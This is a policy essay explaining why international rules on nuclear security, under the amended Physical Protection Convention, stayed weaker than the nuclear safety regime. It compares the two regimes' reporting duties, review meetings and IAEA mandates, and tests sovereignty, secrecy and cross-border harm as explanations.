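# Why international nuclear security stayed weaker than the nuclear safety regime

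## Nuclear safety and nuclear security: two sets of rules for the same facilities

Nuclear safety means preventing accidents at nuclear facilities and limiting their consequences. Nuclear security means preventing, detecting and responding to theft, sabotage and other malicious acts involving nuclear material or facilities. In most countries, a national regulator licenses and inspects nuclear plants and is responsible for both safety and security, as *Harnessing Peaceful Uses* (Case Lackner, Kirsten and Höfter) describes.

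The international arrangements for safety and security differ. Under the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety (the Safety Convention), governments report on their nuclear power plants and question one another about the reports at regular meetings. The main security treaty is the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material (the Physical Protection Convention), which opened for signature in 1980 and at first dealt mostly with material in international transport. An amendment adopted in 2005, in force since 2016, extends it to material and facilities inside each country. Governments that joined accepted general principles of protection, but not a duty to report on how well they follow them.

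### Four events at one reactor site

In a nuclear power station, a pump pushes cooling water past the fuel. The fuel keeps giving off heat after the reactor shuts down, so if the pump and all its backups stop, the fuel can melt and radioactive material can escape. A worn bearing in the pump is therefore a safety problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna body that works on all the fields in this section, defines safety in its *Nuclear Safety and Security Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) as achieving proper operating conditions, preventing accidents and mitigating their consequences, so that workers, the public and the environment are protected from undue radiation risk. Engineers deal with worn bearings through maintenance, a second pump, a separate power supply and an emergency plan in case all of those fail.

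If a technician with a grudge disables the same pump, the water stops and people downwind face the same radiation, but the event is now a matter of security. The 2005 Amendment, whose text appears in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Security* (2026), defines sabotage as a deliberate act against a facility or its material that could "directly or indirectly" endanger people by exposing them to radiation. Disabling the pump therefore counts as sabotage even if the technician never touches the fuel.

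Safety and security differ in practice because a saboteur, unlike a worn bearing, might deliberately target the backup pump as well. In a draft glossary of security terms, the IAEA (2020) notes that safety specialists often calculate risk from the observed or modelled frequency of random events. The likelihood of an attack depends on human decisions, and analysts can very rarely quantify it. A security regulator therefore has to start by judging who might attack and with what, and police and intelligence services hold much of the evidence.

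The IAEA concedes, however, that there is no exact distinction between safety and security. It treats safety as covering harm from radiation whatever its cause, so an emergency plan for melting fuel applies whether the cause is a broken bearing or sabotage. Safety and security measures can also conflict, as when a locked door that slows an intruder also slows an operator running to close a valve.

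The third event is the theft of fresh fuel containing plutonium, which some power stations store. Nothing at the plant breaks, and perhaps nobody there receives any radiation. The danger comes later, possibly in another country, if someone turns the plutonium into an explosive device or scatters it. To prevent theft, the site relies on physical protection, which includes guards, barriers, sensors, access rules and armed response forces. How much protection it needs depends on what a thief could take. The IAEA's recommendations place two kilograms or more of unirradiated plutonium in Category I, which has the strictest requirements. Amounts between 500 grams and two kilograms fall into Category II, and smaller amounts down to just over 15 grams fall into Category III. Spent fuel from an ordinary power reactor also contains plutonium, but it is generally in Category II because it is so radioactive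 that stealing it would be hazardous and cumbersome.

"Physical protection" is an older and narrower term than "nuclear security." Specialists often use the two interchangeably when discussing nuclear material and facilities, though some readers take "physical protection" to exclude computer security and record-keeping for material. Nuclear security also covers other radioactive sources, such as those in hospitals, and material that has already gone missing.

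In the fourth event, the government that owns the station removes the plutonium itself to make a weapon. Guards and fences can't prevent this because the guards answer to that government. Safeguards are meant for this kind of diversion, so they treat the state as a suspect, whereas security rules rely on it to protect the plutonium. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (the Non-Proliferation Treaty), states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the IAEA and let inspectors check the accounts against the material present.

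Safeguards inspectors account for plutonium, but they are not responsible for checking its security. Their accounts might reveal a theft, but only after the plutonium had gone. According to *The IAEA and Nuclear Security* (Boureston and Semmel, 2010), by a former IAEA safeguards analyst and a former American official, an inspector who noticed poor security would have no legal power to report it.

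### What the IAEA may do in each field

States approved the IAEA's founding charter, its Statute, in 1956, and the agency was established the following year. Its powers differ sharply between fields, partly because of the Statute.

Safeguards have the firmest legal basis. The Statute of the IAEA authorises the agency to apply them to material and equipment it supplies and, where states ask, to their other nuclear activities. The Non-Proliferation Treaty then made safeguards obligatory for most countries. Hibbs (2017), in *Why Does the IAEA Do What It Does?*, observes that this legal basis has made governments more determined to pay for safeguards from the agency's regular budget. It also leaves the agency's staff considerable freedom in carrying them out.

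Article III of the Statute expressly authorises the IAEA to establish or adopt safety standards for the "protection of health and minimization of danger to life and property". The agency applies the standards to its own operations and to projects that use materials or services it has provided. It may apply them to a state's own activities only when that state asks. The drafters intended inspectors to have access to the assisted projects at all times and to check health and safety measures as well as the use of material. Hibbs recounts that little came of this. People in the 1950s expected safety inspections much like safeguards inspections, but the agency gave up that aim during the 1970s. From the 1960s it also tried to make its safety standards legally binding, but its Board of Governors, the smaller of its two policy bodies, has never agreed.

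The IAEA's statute has no matching clause for security. The closest provision is in Article IX, which covers nuclear material that members hand over to the agency for others to use. The agency must protect the material it holds against unauthorised removal, sabotage and forcible seizure. So the drafters of 1956 had considered theft and sabotage, but they made the agency responsible for protecting only the material it held itself, not its members' sites.

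Hibbs concludes that the IAEA's security work "has no statutory mandate". But *The International Legal Framework for Nuclear Security* (IAEA, 2011), a collection of treaties and non-binding texts, sets out the "legislative basis" for a security mandate, according to the publisher's description. The two positions can be reconciled because Hibbs is writing about the Statute, and governments can also give an organisation work through later agreements and decisions, as they have done here. The IAEA published its first recommendations on physical protection in 1975 and set up an Office of Nuclear Security in 2002, after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

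This borrowed mandate gives the agency limited powers. According to Boureston and Semmel, it has no standing authority to make a state set up a security system or to verify how a state protects its material, and it advises only on request. In 2009 the agency had roughly $36.7 million available for nuclear security, including donations and funds carried over from earlier years, but less than $1.5 million of it came from the regular budget, to which all members must contribute.

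### Treaty duties, recommendations and pledges

A treaty binds a state in international law only once the state has consented, usually by ratifying it. The IAEA's *CPPNM and its Amendment* explains that the 2005 Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material (CPPNM) binds only those parties to the convention that have separately accepted it. The other parties remain bound by the original, narrower text. The IAEA describes the convention and its Amendment as the only legally binding international undertakings on physical protection, although the United Nations Security Council, which can bind all states, has also ordered them to keep nuclear weapons out of the hands of terrorists and other non-state groups.

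The main international recommendations on nuclear security are in INFCIRC/225, an IAEA information circular on physical protection. A government may follow, adapt or ignore them unless it has separately agreed to be bound by them, for instance in an agreement with the country that supplies its nuclear fuel. Safety standards are also advisory for most purposes.

A political pledge is a public promise without legal force. Governments make such pledges to support the Code of Conduct on the Safety and Security of Radioactive Sources, which covers sources used in medicine and industry. A pledge can still lead to binding domestic rules. After the United States pledged to follow the Code, Congress wrote its main points into a statute in 2005, and the American nuclear regulator then issued orders and regulations that its licence holders must obey.

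The binding rules on nuclear security tend to be less precise than the non-binding ones. Parties to the Amendment must apply its twelve Fundamental Principles "insofar as is reasonable and practicable", which leaves governments considerable discretion. The IAEA's recommendations, INFCIRC/225, are more detailed but bind almost no one by themselves. Boureston and Semmel judged the version then current to be more specific than the amended convention but still very vague, and they warned that a plant could comply with the recommendations and remain poorly protected.

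The first of two common procedures for checking on states is peer review, in which experts or officials from other states examine one state's arrangements. Some reviews involve a visit. Through its International Physical Protection Advisory Service, the IAEA sends a team, at a government's invitation, to compare the country's physical protection with INFCIRC/225. Other reviews take place largely on paper and in meetings, as under the Safety Convention, where each government submits a report for the others to question.

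The second procedure is the review conference, where a treaty's parties examine how it is carried out and whether it is still adequate. They can do this without looking closely at any one country. The parties to the 2005 Amendment held their first conference from 28 March to 1 April 2022 and, according to the IAEA, agreed by consensus that the amended convention was adequate in the prevailing circumstances. They will hold another on 5–9 April 2027. *A Roadmap to the 2027 A/CPPNM Review Conference* (Neakrase, 2025) attributes that date to a request by a majority of the parties, which was necessary because the treaty does not automatically schedule conferences after the first.

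### The puzzle

Governments have agreed to a binding treaty on nuclear security, which since 2016 has covered civilian material and facilities within their own borders. It obliges each party to run a system of physical protection and lists the principles on which to build it. The safety regime is not especially strict. The IAEA cannot order an unsafe reactor to close, its standards are mostly advisory, and responsibility for a plant rests with the state that has jurisdiction over it.

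The safety and security rules therefore differ in degree, mainly in what states must show each other. Parties to the Safety Convention must report regularly in writing on their performance to foreign officials, who may ask difficult questions. The amended Physical Protection Convention requires parties to submit their relevant laws and regulations, but not to report how well their guards, fences and access controls work. It needs explaining why security rules stayed weaker in this respect, since many of the same governments were dealing with the same sites through the same agency.

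In a leaflet on the convention, the IAEA warns that the consequences of malicious acts with nuclear material "would transcend boundaries", and in the next sentence it says that responsibility for security "rests entirely with the State". One could say much the same about reactor accidents, yet governments agreed to question one another regularly about safety, which makes the gap between the two regimes look stranger.

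The three main candidate explanations are sovereignty, secrecy and spillover. Sovereignty matters because guarding nuclear sites against armed attackers involves police, soldiers and intelligence services, which governments are reluctant to open to foreign judgement. Secrecy matters because a report detailed enough for foreign reviewers to assess a site's defences could also help an attacker defeat them. Spillover is harm to people outside the state whose precautions failed. Fallout from an accident visibly affects neighbouring countries, which then press for a say in those precautions, while the eventual victims of a theft are harder to identify in advance.

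## What the safety and security treaties require

Since its 2005 Amendment took effect, the Physical Protection Convention has covered a wider range of civilian nuclear activity than the Safety Convention. The IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) applies to land-based civil nuclear power plants and to storage and handling facilities on the same site that directly serve them. It does not cover research reactors or fuel factories elsewhere. Under the consolidated text in the Centre for International Law's *2005 Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2005), the Physical Protection Convention applies to civilian nuclear material in use, storage and transport, so it covers research reactors and fuel factories as well as power stations.

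Article 2 of the amended convention excludes material "used or retained for military purposes" and any facility that contains it. In the preamble, the parties merely record their understanding that such material receives stringent protection. The Safety Convention also excludes military reactors, but the exemption probably matters more for security, because a bomb-maker would most want to steal the plutonium and highly enriched uranium that armed forces keep for weapons.

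The security treaty has more members than the safety treaty, so a shortage of members doesn't explain why the security regime is weaker. On 15 May 2025 the IAEA counted 165 parties to the Physical Protection Convention. Of these, 138 had also joined the Amendment, and the other 27 had only the duties in the original 1980 text. The Convention on Nuclear Safety had 98 parties in April 2026 (97 states and Euratom, the European Union's atomic energy community), according to its *Summary Report* (2026). Thirty-seven of the 98 had nuclear power plants in operation, under construction or permanently shut down. Iran, which has a nuclear power plant, is not a party.

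| | Safety Convention | Amended Physical Protection Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of protection | General duties on regulation, design, operation and emergency planning; no technical standards | A national protection system and twelve general principles; specific levels only for international transport |
| Reports to other states | Before every review meeting, a report on how the state carries out each obligation | Laws and regulations only |
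| Scheduled review | Meetings at most three years apart | One conference; later ones only if a majority asks, at least five years apart |
| Publication | A public summary of each meeting; debates stay confidential | None required |

### The standard of protection

Parties to the Safety Convention must license their nuclear plants, inspect them and enforce the rules, if necessary by revoking a licence. They must give the regulator adequate powers, staff and money, and keep it effectively separate from any body that promotes nuclear energy. Other articles cover quality assurance, siting, design, emergency plans and staff competence.

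Most of these articles require a government to "take the appropriate steps" towards some result, and few contain a number or a test. Article 15, for instance, requires that radiation doses stay as low as reasonably achievable and that nobody receives more than the limit, which each country sets for itself.

Article 6 comes closest to a strict requirement. Each party must review its existing plants as soon as possible after joining and, where necessary, urgently make all reasonably practicable improvements. If a plant cannot reach the required level, the government must plan to close it as soon as practically possible. But the government can consider the country's energy supply and the social, environmental and economic effects when it sets the date, which gives it several grounds for delay if it wants to keep an old reactor running.

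The Safety Convention does not make the IAEA's detailed technical standards binding. In the preamble, the parties describe a commitment to fundamental safety principles rather than to "detailed safety standards", and treat international guidelines as a source of guidance.

After the 2011 disaster at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, Russia and Switzerland first proposed making the IAEA's standards and peer reviews compulsory, as Hibbs (2015) recounts in *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards*. Several large nuclear states, including China, India and the United States, rejected the proposal as an infringement on their sovereignty.

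Switzerland tried again in December 2013 with a narrower proposal to amend Article 18, on design and construction, to include specific safety targets for both existing and new reactors. Many parties had no objection in principle to targets for new reactors. Countries with older reactors, above all the United States, replied that modern safety features would be prohibitively expensive to fit and in some cases impossible, so the plants would have to close. Most European governments backed the amendment. They had made owners upgrade old plants for years, in electricity markets where regulation and monopoly made the cost easier to bear.

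The parties debated for eight days at the April 2014 review meeting without settling the matter, and called a diplomatic conference for February 2015. By the time it opened, opponents had virtually ensured that the amendment would fail and that a non-binding statement would replace it. In that statement, the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, the parties adopted the aim of designing, siting and building new plants to prevent accidents and, if one happens, to avoid early or large releases of radioactive material. They promised to assess existing plants regularly against that aim and to make reasonably practicable improvements in a timely manner. France's nuclear regulator, which had supported the amendment, called the outcome a setback because it left the parties' legal duties no stronger than before.

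The most specific binding rules on security cover transport. They date from the original 1980 treaty and are more concrete than anything in the Safety Convention. For example, three kilograms of fresh plutonium carried by lorry from one country to another is a Category I load. Under the 1980 text, reproduced in *The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (IAEA), escorts must keep the load under constant surveillance and be able to reach response forces quickly. If it is stored in a warehouse on the way, the warehouse must have guards and a physical barrier with few entrances, and admit only people whose trustworthiness has been checked. A party may not authorise the export until it has assurances that the plutonium will have this protection for the whole journey.

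But the rules cover nuclear material only from when it leaves the sender's facility until it arrives at the receiver's. In 1980 the parties accepted no duty to guard the building where the material had been stored beforehand, perhaps for years. They stressed the importance of domestic protection in the preamble, but in Article 2 they reserved their sovereign rights over domestic material except where the treaty expressly committed them. The treaty's domestic commitments concerned crime and recovery. Each party had to make the theft of nuclear material a punishable offence, prosecute or extradite suspects found on its territory, and help other states recover stolen material.

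The 2005 Amendment added the missing duty to protect. Article 2A requires each party to run an "appropriate physical protection regime" for civilian nuclear material and facilities under its jurisdiction. The regime must guard against theft and sabotage, include measures to find missing material quickly, and limit the radiological consequences if sabotage succeeds. Each party must also have laws on physical protection and an authority responsible for carrying them out. The annex that specifies escorts and barriers still applies only to international transport. Inside the country, the twelve Fundamental Principles apply instead.

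Those principles leave a lot to the government applying them. The drafters limited all twelve to what is "reasonable and practicable" and wrote most of them with "should" instead of the firmer "shall". Principle G bases protection on the state's own evaluation of the threat, so two neighbours with identical power stations may lawfully prepare for very different attackers. A government may also exclude material from the regime if it reasonably decides that the material doesn't need to be covered, given its type, its quantity and the likely consequences of an attack. It is then enough to protect that material according to "prudent management practice".

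Still, much of the security treaty's content is the same as the Safety Convention's. In both, the regulator licenses, inspects and penalises, and it should be independent of anyone promoting nuclear energy. The licence holder has the main responsibility, and protection comes in several layers, backed by emergency plans. The sentence on quality assurance is almost identical, with "physical protection" in place of "nuclear safety". The Safety Convention is firmer because its provisions are duties, while the security treaty's are mostly recommendations that states have a general duty to apply. The advantage is modest, because the Safety Convention's phrase "appropriate steps" also gives governments considerable discretion.

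### Reports to other states

The two treaties differ far more in what a government must tell others. Article 5 of the Safety Convention requires each party to submit a report before every review meeting on the measures it has taken to implement each of its obligations. A government therefore has to account for its inspections, its regulator's independence, the training of reactor staff and the testing of emergency plans. Under Article 20, all the other parties must then have a reasonable opportunity to discuss the report and ask for clarification, and parties with no reactors have the same right to do so.

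Neighbours have further rights. When a government plans a new power plant, Article 17 requires it to have procedures for consulting nearby parties that the plant could affect. If they ask, it must give them enough information to assess for themselves the likely safety impact on their territory. Article 16 requires a government to see that the authorities of nearby states have appropriate information for their own emergency planning.

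These reports can be unreliable because governments write them about themselves. In its 2010 report, which Hibbs quotes, Japan stated that it "has ensured implementation of the CNS" (the Safety Convention). The Fukushima disaster followed a few months later. Hibbs judges in retrospect that Japan had probably not been meeting the convention's requirements on the independence of the regulator and the siting of plants. He adds that the convention has no means of compelling states to comply. The duty to report therefore gives other governments something to question but doesn't guarantee that the account is accurate.

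A party to the Physical Protection Convention owes the other parties much less. Article 14 requires it to inform the depositary, the IAEA's Director General, of the laws and regulations that give effect to the treaty. The Director General periodically passes them on to the other parties. A foreign official can learn from a regulation that a plant must have an alarmed fence, but not whether the alarm works or whether anyone responds to it.

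Some parties seem to have neglected even the duty to send in their laws. In September 2024 the IAEA's General Conference, the yearly meeting of its member states, reminded all parties to do so "without further delay", according to the IAEA.

Governments have to share most other information only when something has gone wrong or a credible threat has appeared. After a theft, a party must take steps to inform the states that appear to it to be concerned. After sabotage, it must inform those that "in its view" are likely to suffer radiological effects. In both cases, Article 5 lets the government of the country where the crime happened decide whom to inform. If the suspect and the stolen material never leave the country, Article 14 does not require the government to provide information about the criminal proceedings.

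A smaller contrast within Article 5 of the amended convention supports the same conclusion. Parties "shall" consult one another, as appropriate, to obtain guidance on protecting material in international transport, but a party "may" do so for domestic protection.

Secrecy rules alone cannot account for this difference, because the Safety Convention has them too. Its Article 27 preserves each party's rights under its own law to protect information from disclosure, expressly including information about national security and the physical protection of nuclear materials and installations. Parties that receive protected information may use it only for the purpose for which it was shared. Similarly, under Article 6 of the Physical Protection Convention, no party has to provide information that its own law forbids it to communicate, or whose disclosure would jeopardise its security or the protection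 of its nuclear material. The 2005 Amendment also requires a state that receives another's confidential information to get that state's consent before passing it on.

Governments therefore had a model from 1994 for combining compulsory reports with a right to withhold information. It might have worked less well for security, because a safety report can omit everything about guards and still fully describe the cooling system, inspections and emergency drills, while a security report with the same omissions could be quite thin. Even so, a government could presumably disclose how often its regulator inspects security, or whether that regulator can impose penalties, without helping a thief.

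### Scheduled review

The Safety Convention requires review meetings no more than three years apart, while the Physical Protection Convention sets a minimum interval between reviews. Each safety meeting sets the date of the next. The parties to the Safety Convention met in Vienna from 13 to 24 April 2026 and will meet again from 9 to 20 April 2029. Article 24 of that convention obliges every party to attend.

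For security, Article 16 of the amended convention required one conference, five years after the Amendment came into force. A majority of the parties can require further conferences, as it did for April 2027, but they must be at least five years apart.

The Safety Convention's timetable required at least five review meetings in the treaty's first fifteen years. For the first fifteen years of the 2005 Amendment, Article 16 guarantees only one conference and allows at most three.

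Safety delegates review the reports of individual countries, while a security conference reviews how the parties are carrying out the convention in general and whether its text is still adequate "in the light of the then prevailing situation". Security delegates may discuss a particular country if it volunteers information, but no article requires countries to submit national reports for review.

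Most of these provisions date from 1980. The treaty text in the NPT Briefing Book shows that the original Article 16 already provided for a single conference after five years and for later ones if a majority requested them. In 2005 governments kept that wording but restarted the five-year period, and they left the Article 14 duty to submit laws unchanged. They greatly widened what a state must protect, but the arrangements for checking on it stayed almost exactly as they were when the treaty dealt mainly with shipments.

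The security treaty has stronger provisions for settling disputes than the safety treaty. If parties to the Safety Convention disagree over its meaning or application, Article 29 requires them only to consult at a meeting. Under Article 17 of the Physical Protection Convention, a party that cannot settle a dispute by negotiation can take it to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states. Governments may opt out of this when they join. Even those that have not opted out would find it hard to bring a case over poor protection, because a state that never sees how another guards its plutonium will rarely have the evidence.

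### Publication

After each safety meeting, the parties must adopt by consensus and publish a document covering the issues discussed and the conclusions reached. The delegates' discussion of individual reports stays confidential.

The Convention on Nuclear Safety does not require governments to publish their national reports. According to its April 2026 summary report, however, the IAEA will post each one on its website 90 days after the meeting unless the government concerned objects. Twelve parties had already posted theirs there by the time of the meeting.

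The Physical Protection Convention does not require its parties to publish anything. The IAEA passes the laws they send it to the other parties. A conference may end without a public document, though the parties chose to adopt an outcome document in 2022.

### Related treaties and the Security Council's resolution

In 1997 governments adopted a second safety treaty, the Joint Convention on spent fuel and radioactive waste, which fills part of the gap left by the Safety Convention's narrow scope. It uses the same method of supervision, in which parties submit national reports and review them at meetings no more than three years apart. In the preamble, the parties recognise every state's right to ban imports of foreign spent fuel and radioactive waste (Tractatenblad, 1999).

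Two further instruments strengthen security law without adding a recurring review in which governments question one another. Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted on 28 April 2004, requires all states, whichever treaties they have joined, to maintain "appropriate" and "effective" physical protection for materials that could contribute to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The Council did not define either term. It called on states to send a first report to a committee within six months. The International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism (the Nuclear Terrorism Convention), from 2005, is mainly a criminal law treaty. Under the articles in the NPT Briefing Book, it is an offence to possess radioactive material with intent to kill, to damage a nuclear facility with the same intent in a way that risks a release, or to make a credible threat to do so. The convention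 covers radioactive material in general, including sources that cannot be made into a nuclear explosive. On protection, it asks parties to make every effort to adopt appropriate measures, taking the IAEA's recommendations into account.

### Where the real difference lies

Security law is stronger than safety law in some ways. Its treaties have more parties, provide a route to court, and set more exact rules for transport. It also includes a Security Council resolution that binds every country.

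Unlike the Safety Convention, the Physical Protection Convention imposes no standing duty on governments to account for their performance. Thirteen parties to the Safety Convention submitted no report for the 2026 meeting, but a party that fails to report is breaking a rule, and the others can see that it has. Under the Physical Protection Convention, a government that has sent in its laws can stay silent about how well it guards its plutonium without breaking any rule.

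Regular reporting can also give some weight to promises that are not binding. The 2015 Vienna Declaration created no legal duty, yet governments have since reported on its principles, and at the 2026 meeting the parties recorded that the national reports confirmed "continued alignment" with them. The pressure is mild, and the governments applying it are also under review, but a state that made the 2015 promise has to expect questions about it from foreign regulators every three years. A state that makes a similar promise about physical security can expect such questions only if it agrees to answer them.

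## How sovereignty, secrecy and cross-border harm could explain the gap

An explanation of the gap must apply more to security than to safety, since many of the same governments joined both treaties. It must also explain both the loose rules and the missing reports. Several plausible explanations meet only one of these requirements.

### Sovereignty

The sovereignty argument is that nuclear security depends more on the state than safety does. A company can maintain pumps and train reactor staff by itself, but it can't gather intelligence on terrorist groups, and it may need the police or the army to defeat a large armed attack. Control over such forces is central to statehood, so a government gives up more sovereignty by letting foreigners assess them than by reporting on its cooling systems.

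The way countries regulate nuclear security gives the argument some support. Security regulators rely on police and intelligence evidence, which goes into the design basis threat, a document describing the attackers a plant must be able to defeat. In France, an authority independent of the government enforces the safety rules, but a department of the energy ministry oversees security. The French reasoning is that an independent body could hardly judge how well the ministries responsible for national security would respond to an attack.

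Matthew Bunn, a Harvard specialist in nuclear security, told the Harvard Gazette (*Our nuclear insecurity*, 2014) that governments treat the level of protection as "a sovereign matter for each country". Governments guard their sovereignty in other areas of security too. In *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* (2003), the economist Sandler observed that virtually every European Union country kept its own commando unit for rescuing hostages. A shared unit would have cost less and had more practice, but governments did not want to ask each other's permission in a crisis. According to a working paper from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, many states also distrust new obligations from international bodies that they see as dominated by Western security agendas.

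If sovereignty is the main cause, we would expect governments to reject outside scrutiny of guards and police even when it would reveal nothing useful to an attacker. We would also expect them to reject it in other fields that depend on police. Aviation fits this second prediction poorly because, as Decker and Rauhut point out, states must meet treaty standards and undergo regular mandatory audits.

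The sovereignty explanation has two further difficulties. Governments also invoked sovereignty against compulsory safety standards and reviews, so it explains the gap only if it is a much stronger motive for security. Many states have also not treated guarding nuclear material as a vital function. According to *Cultures of nuclear security* (Bunn, 2018), the United States had no security rules for privately owned nuclear material until 1969, and most countries still leave decisions about such rules to a small group of low-level officials inside the regulator. A government that neglects its guards may still resent foreigners who ask about them, but it would then be objecting to being judged, and it might be expected to object to safety reviews for the same reason.

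### Secrecy

A reviewer needs details such as where the sensors are, how many guards are on duty and how long reinforcements take to arrive, all of which would also help an attacker. If these details were shared with all parties to the 2005 Amendment, of which there are well over a hundred, a leak from any one of them could expose a site. Safety information carries less of this risk. Reporting a cracked pipe does not make it more likely to fail, and other operators can then check their own pipes.

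The best evidence for the secrecy argument comes from the US programme that helped the former Soviet states secure and dismantle weapons after 1991. Bunn, who had worked on the problem in the White House, judged in *Cooperation to Secure Nuclear Stockpiles* (2006) that secrecy and lingering suspicion were perhaps the greatest obstacles. Russian security managers had spent their careers keeping American spies out, and now they had to show Americans the weaknesses in their security. The two governments never agreed how to verify the dismantling of even one warhead without exposing secrets.

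If secrecy is the main reason for the gap, we would expect governments to share details with a few trusted partners but not with a large assembly. They would have little objection to sharing general facts, or weaknesses they have already repaired. Countries would also draw the line between public and secret in roughly the same place, since attackers everywhere could use the same kinds of information.

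*Threat Perceptions and Drivers of Change in Nuclear Security Around the World* (Bunn and Harrell, 2014) reports an anonymous 2012 survey of experts from 18 countries, which allows a partial check of these predictions. Most of the experts managed security at a site with weapons-usable material or worked for a national regulator. Nearly all their countries had hosted a security review by another state or by a team under the IAEA, so the first prediction holds up well. The third prediction does not hold up well, since experts from five countries said their governments published "substantial" information about nuclear security, while experts from four others and one of the three Russians reported "little if any". Most of the rest described something in between.

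The respondents were more forthcoming than the researchers had expected. They could decline any question as too sensitive, but few did, and only two declined to compare their country's design basis threat with the published summary of the American one. The survey avoided asking what defences were in place, and people who agree to answer such questions are probably more open than those who refuse. Still, the variation among respondents suggests that what counts as secret depends a good deal on national habit.

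Secrecy therefore doesn't explain why governments aren't required to submit even a security report with few details. Bunn and Harrell proposed an international database of security incidents that would leave out weaknesses that hadn't yet been fixed. Nuclear operators already share analyses of safety incidents in much the same way.

### Spillover

The argument from cross-border harm is the most intuitive of the three. After the Fukushima disaster, then United Nations Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon said that "the effects of nuclear accidents respect no borders" (Luongo 2012). Governments that want a say in how a neighbour runs its reactors give the neighbour a say in return, because an accident at their own reactors could harm the neighbour.

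But the argument explains the gap only if security failures do less harm abroad than safety failures. That is almost certainly false for theft. A bomb made from stolen plutonium could go off in any country, and Bunn expects that a terrorist nuclear explosion anywhere would halt much of world trade for a time.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a disaster would cost 5,000 and that a government can lower the yearly chance of it by one percentage point by spending 10 a year on extra protection. On average, the protection prevents a loss of 50 a year. That makes it a bargain for the world as a whole, but whether the government itself gains depends on where the harm would fall.

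| Invented figures, per year | Reactor accident | Sabotage of the reactor | Theft of plutonium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the state | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Share of harm at home | 60% | 60% | 5% |
| Benefit at home | 30 | 30 | 2.5 |
| Benefit abroad | 20 | 20 | 47.5 |
| Would the state pay without a treaty? | Yes | Yes | No |

Suppose a protective measure costs 10 and prevents 50 in harm. A government that counts only harm to its own people will pay for it if at least a fifth of that harm would fall at home. If the measure guards against accidents, it prevents 30 in domestic harm, so the government adopts it without a treaty. If it guards against theft, it prevents only 2.5 at home, so the government does nothing, even though foreigners would have gained 47.5. Theft has the larger spillover and therefore the stronger case for a treaty, yet governments have built a stronger international regime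 for safety than for security.

The case for reporting is also stronger for theft than for accidents. Imagine twenty identical states, each with one such site and each likely to suffer 5% of the harm from a theft at any of them. If all twenty pay for protection, each spends 10 and avoids a loss of 50. If one of them secretly stops paying, it saves 10 and loses only 2.5. Each state gains from the agreement but would gain a little more by cheating, so each has good reason to want to check on the others. Checking matters less with accidents, because protection saves a state more than it spends even if only the harm at home is counted.

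Economists call this a collective-action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all contributed, but each does better by leaving the effort to others. Sandler gives a similar example of two countries facing the same terrorist group. A country that attacks the group's base loses 6, but each attack gains both countries 4. A country that attacks alone therefore ends up with –2 and the other with 4. If both attack, each ends up with 2. But each does better by not attacking, whatever the other does, so neither attacks and both get nothing.

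Sandler also predicts too little protection where most victims are foreigners, and gives Greece as an example. He says the group 17 November, which targeted Americans and other foreigners there, carried out 146 attacks and killed 22 people from 1973 onwards. The first arrests came in 2002, after one of its bombs went off by accident.

States that expect to be victims can also pay for protection in other countries. In the invented example, foreigners would need to contribute only 7.5 to make guarding the plutonium worthwhile for its owner. In 1991 the US Congress authorised up to $400 million to help control and dismantle the Soviet arsenal, and in 2002 the United States pledged $10 billion over ten years, which seven other industrial democracies promised to match. Only part of this money went on guarding nuclear material. But the payments let the country most worried about theft deal directly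 with the sites that worried it most, which may have weakened its interest in a general duty to report.

Nobody knows the real shares in this calculation, and Bunn found little or no sign that governments weigh marginal risk against marginal cost when they write security rules. The result also depends heavily on the odds. If the same protection cut the yearly chance of disaster by only a tenth of a percentage point, it would prevent an average loss of 5 and would not be worth 10 to anyone. Two governments whose estimates of the likelihood of theft differ tenfold can therefore disagree about whether a treaty is worth having, even if both reason correctly.

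### A visible event, known neighbours and mutual exposure

The spillover argument fits sabotage less well than theft, because sabotage can release the same radiation from the same building as an accident. Podvig (2011) pointed out in *Global Nuclear Security*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, that most of the damage to the Fukushima reactors came from the loss of their power supply. A tsunami cut the power there, but attackers might do the same, and Podvig thought sabotage could do as much damage as an accident, or more. Bunn agrees, and adds that attackers might drain a pool of spent fuel and start a fire. He considers such an attack difficult but not impossible.

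People downwind of a nuclear plant have as much reason to fear sabotage as a tsunami, and the invented figures for the two are identical. The amount of harm that crosses borders therefore can't explain why governments report to their neighbours on preventing tsunami damage but not on preventing sabotage.

A revised explanation would examine what leads countries to demand a say in how their neighbours manage nuclear risks. They may need a visible event, such as the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, to show that the danger is real. The people at risk may have to be identifiable in advance, as they are when they live within reach of a particular reactor. Each country may also have to be exposed to risk from the other, so that its government gains from the other's answers even though it has something to lose from being questioned itself.

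Theft has none of these features to the same degree. No known theft has led to a nuclear explosion, nobody can say which city a stolen bomb would reach, and some countries are more likely targets than others. Sandler notes that terrorists concentrated their hatred on the United States, Israel and the United Kingdom, while other countries did not expect to be targets. Sabotage, like an accident, could expose neighbouring countries to harm from each other's reactors, but no attack has yet caused a large release of radiation from a power reactor.

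Hibbs similarly argues that severe accidents created the political will to expand the IAEA's safety work. Security events have been less spectacular, he says, and a dramatic one would certainly increase support. Sitara Noor, writing for the Lowy Institute (2026), explains that attention is hard to sustain without such an event because security succeeds when nothing happens, so the threat comes to seem abstract.

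This version can be tested on sabotage. If known neighbours and mutual exposure are enough to make governments demand reports, countries next to foreign reactors should have demanded them on protection against sabotage as well as accidents. If governments also need a visible event before they act, they should not have pressed for reports on sabotage.

The Physical Protection Convention is most specific about international shipments. This may be because they have identifiable parties, which are the sender, the receiver and the countries on the route. But sovereignty could also explain it, since a shipment, unlike material in storage, leaves its owner's territory. The convention also opened for signature 14 years before the Safety Convention, so the lack of a disaster did not prevent a treaty, though it may have prevented one with regular questioning of member states.

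### The weakest-link problem

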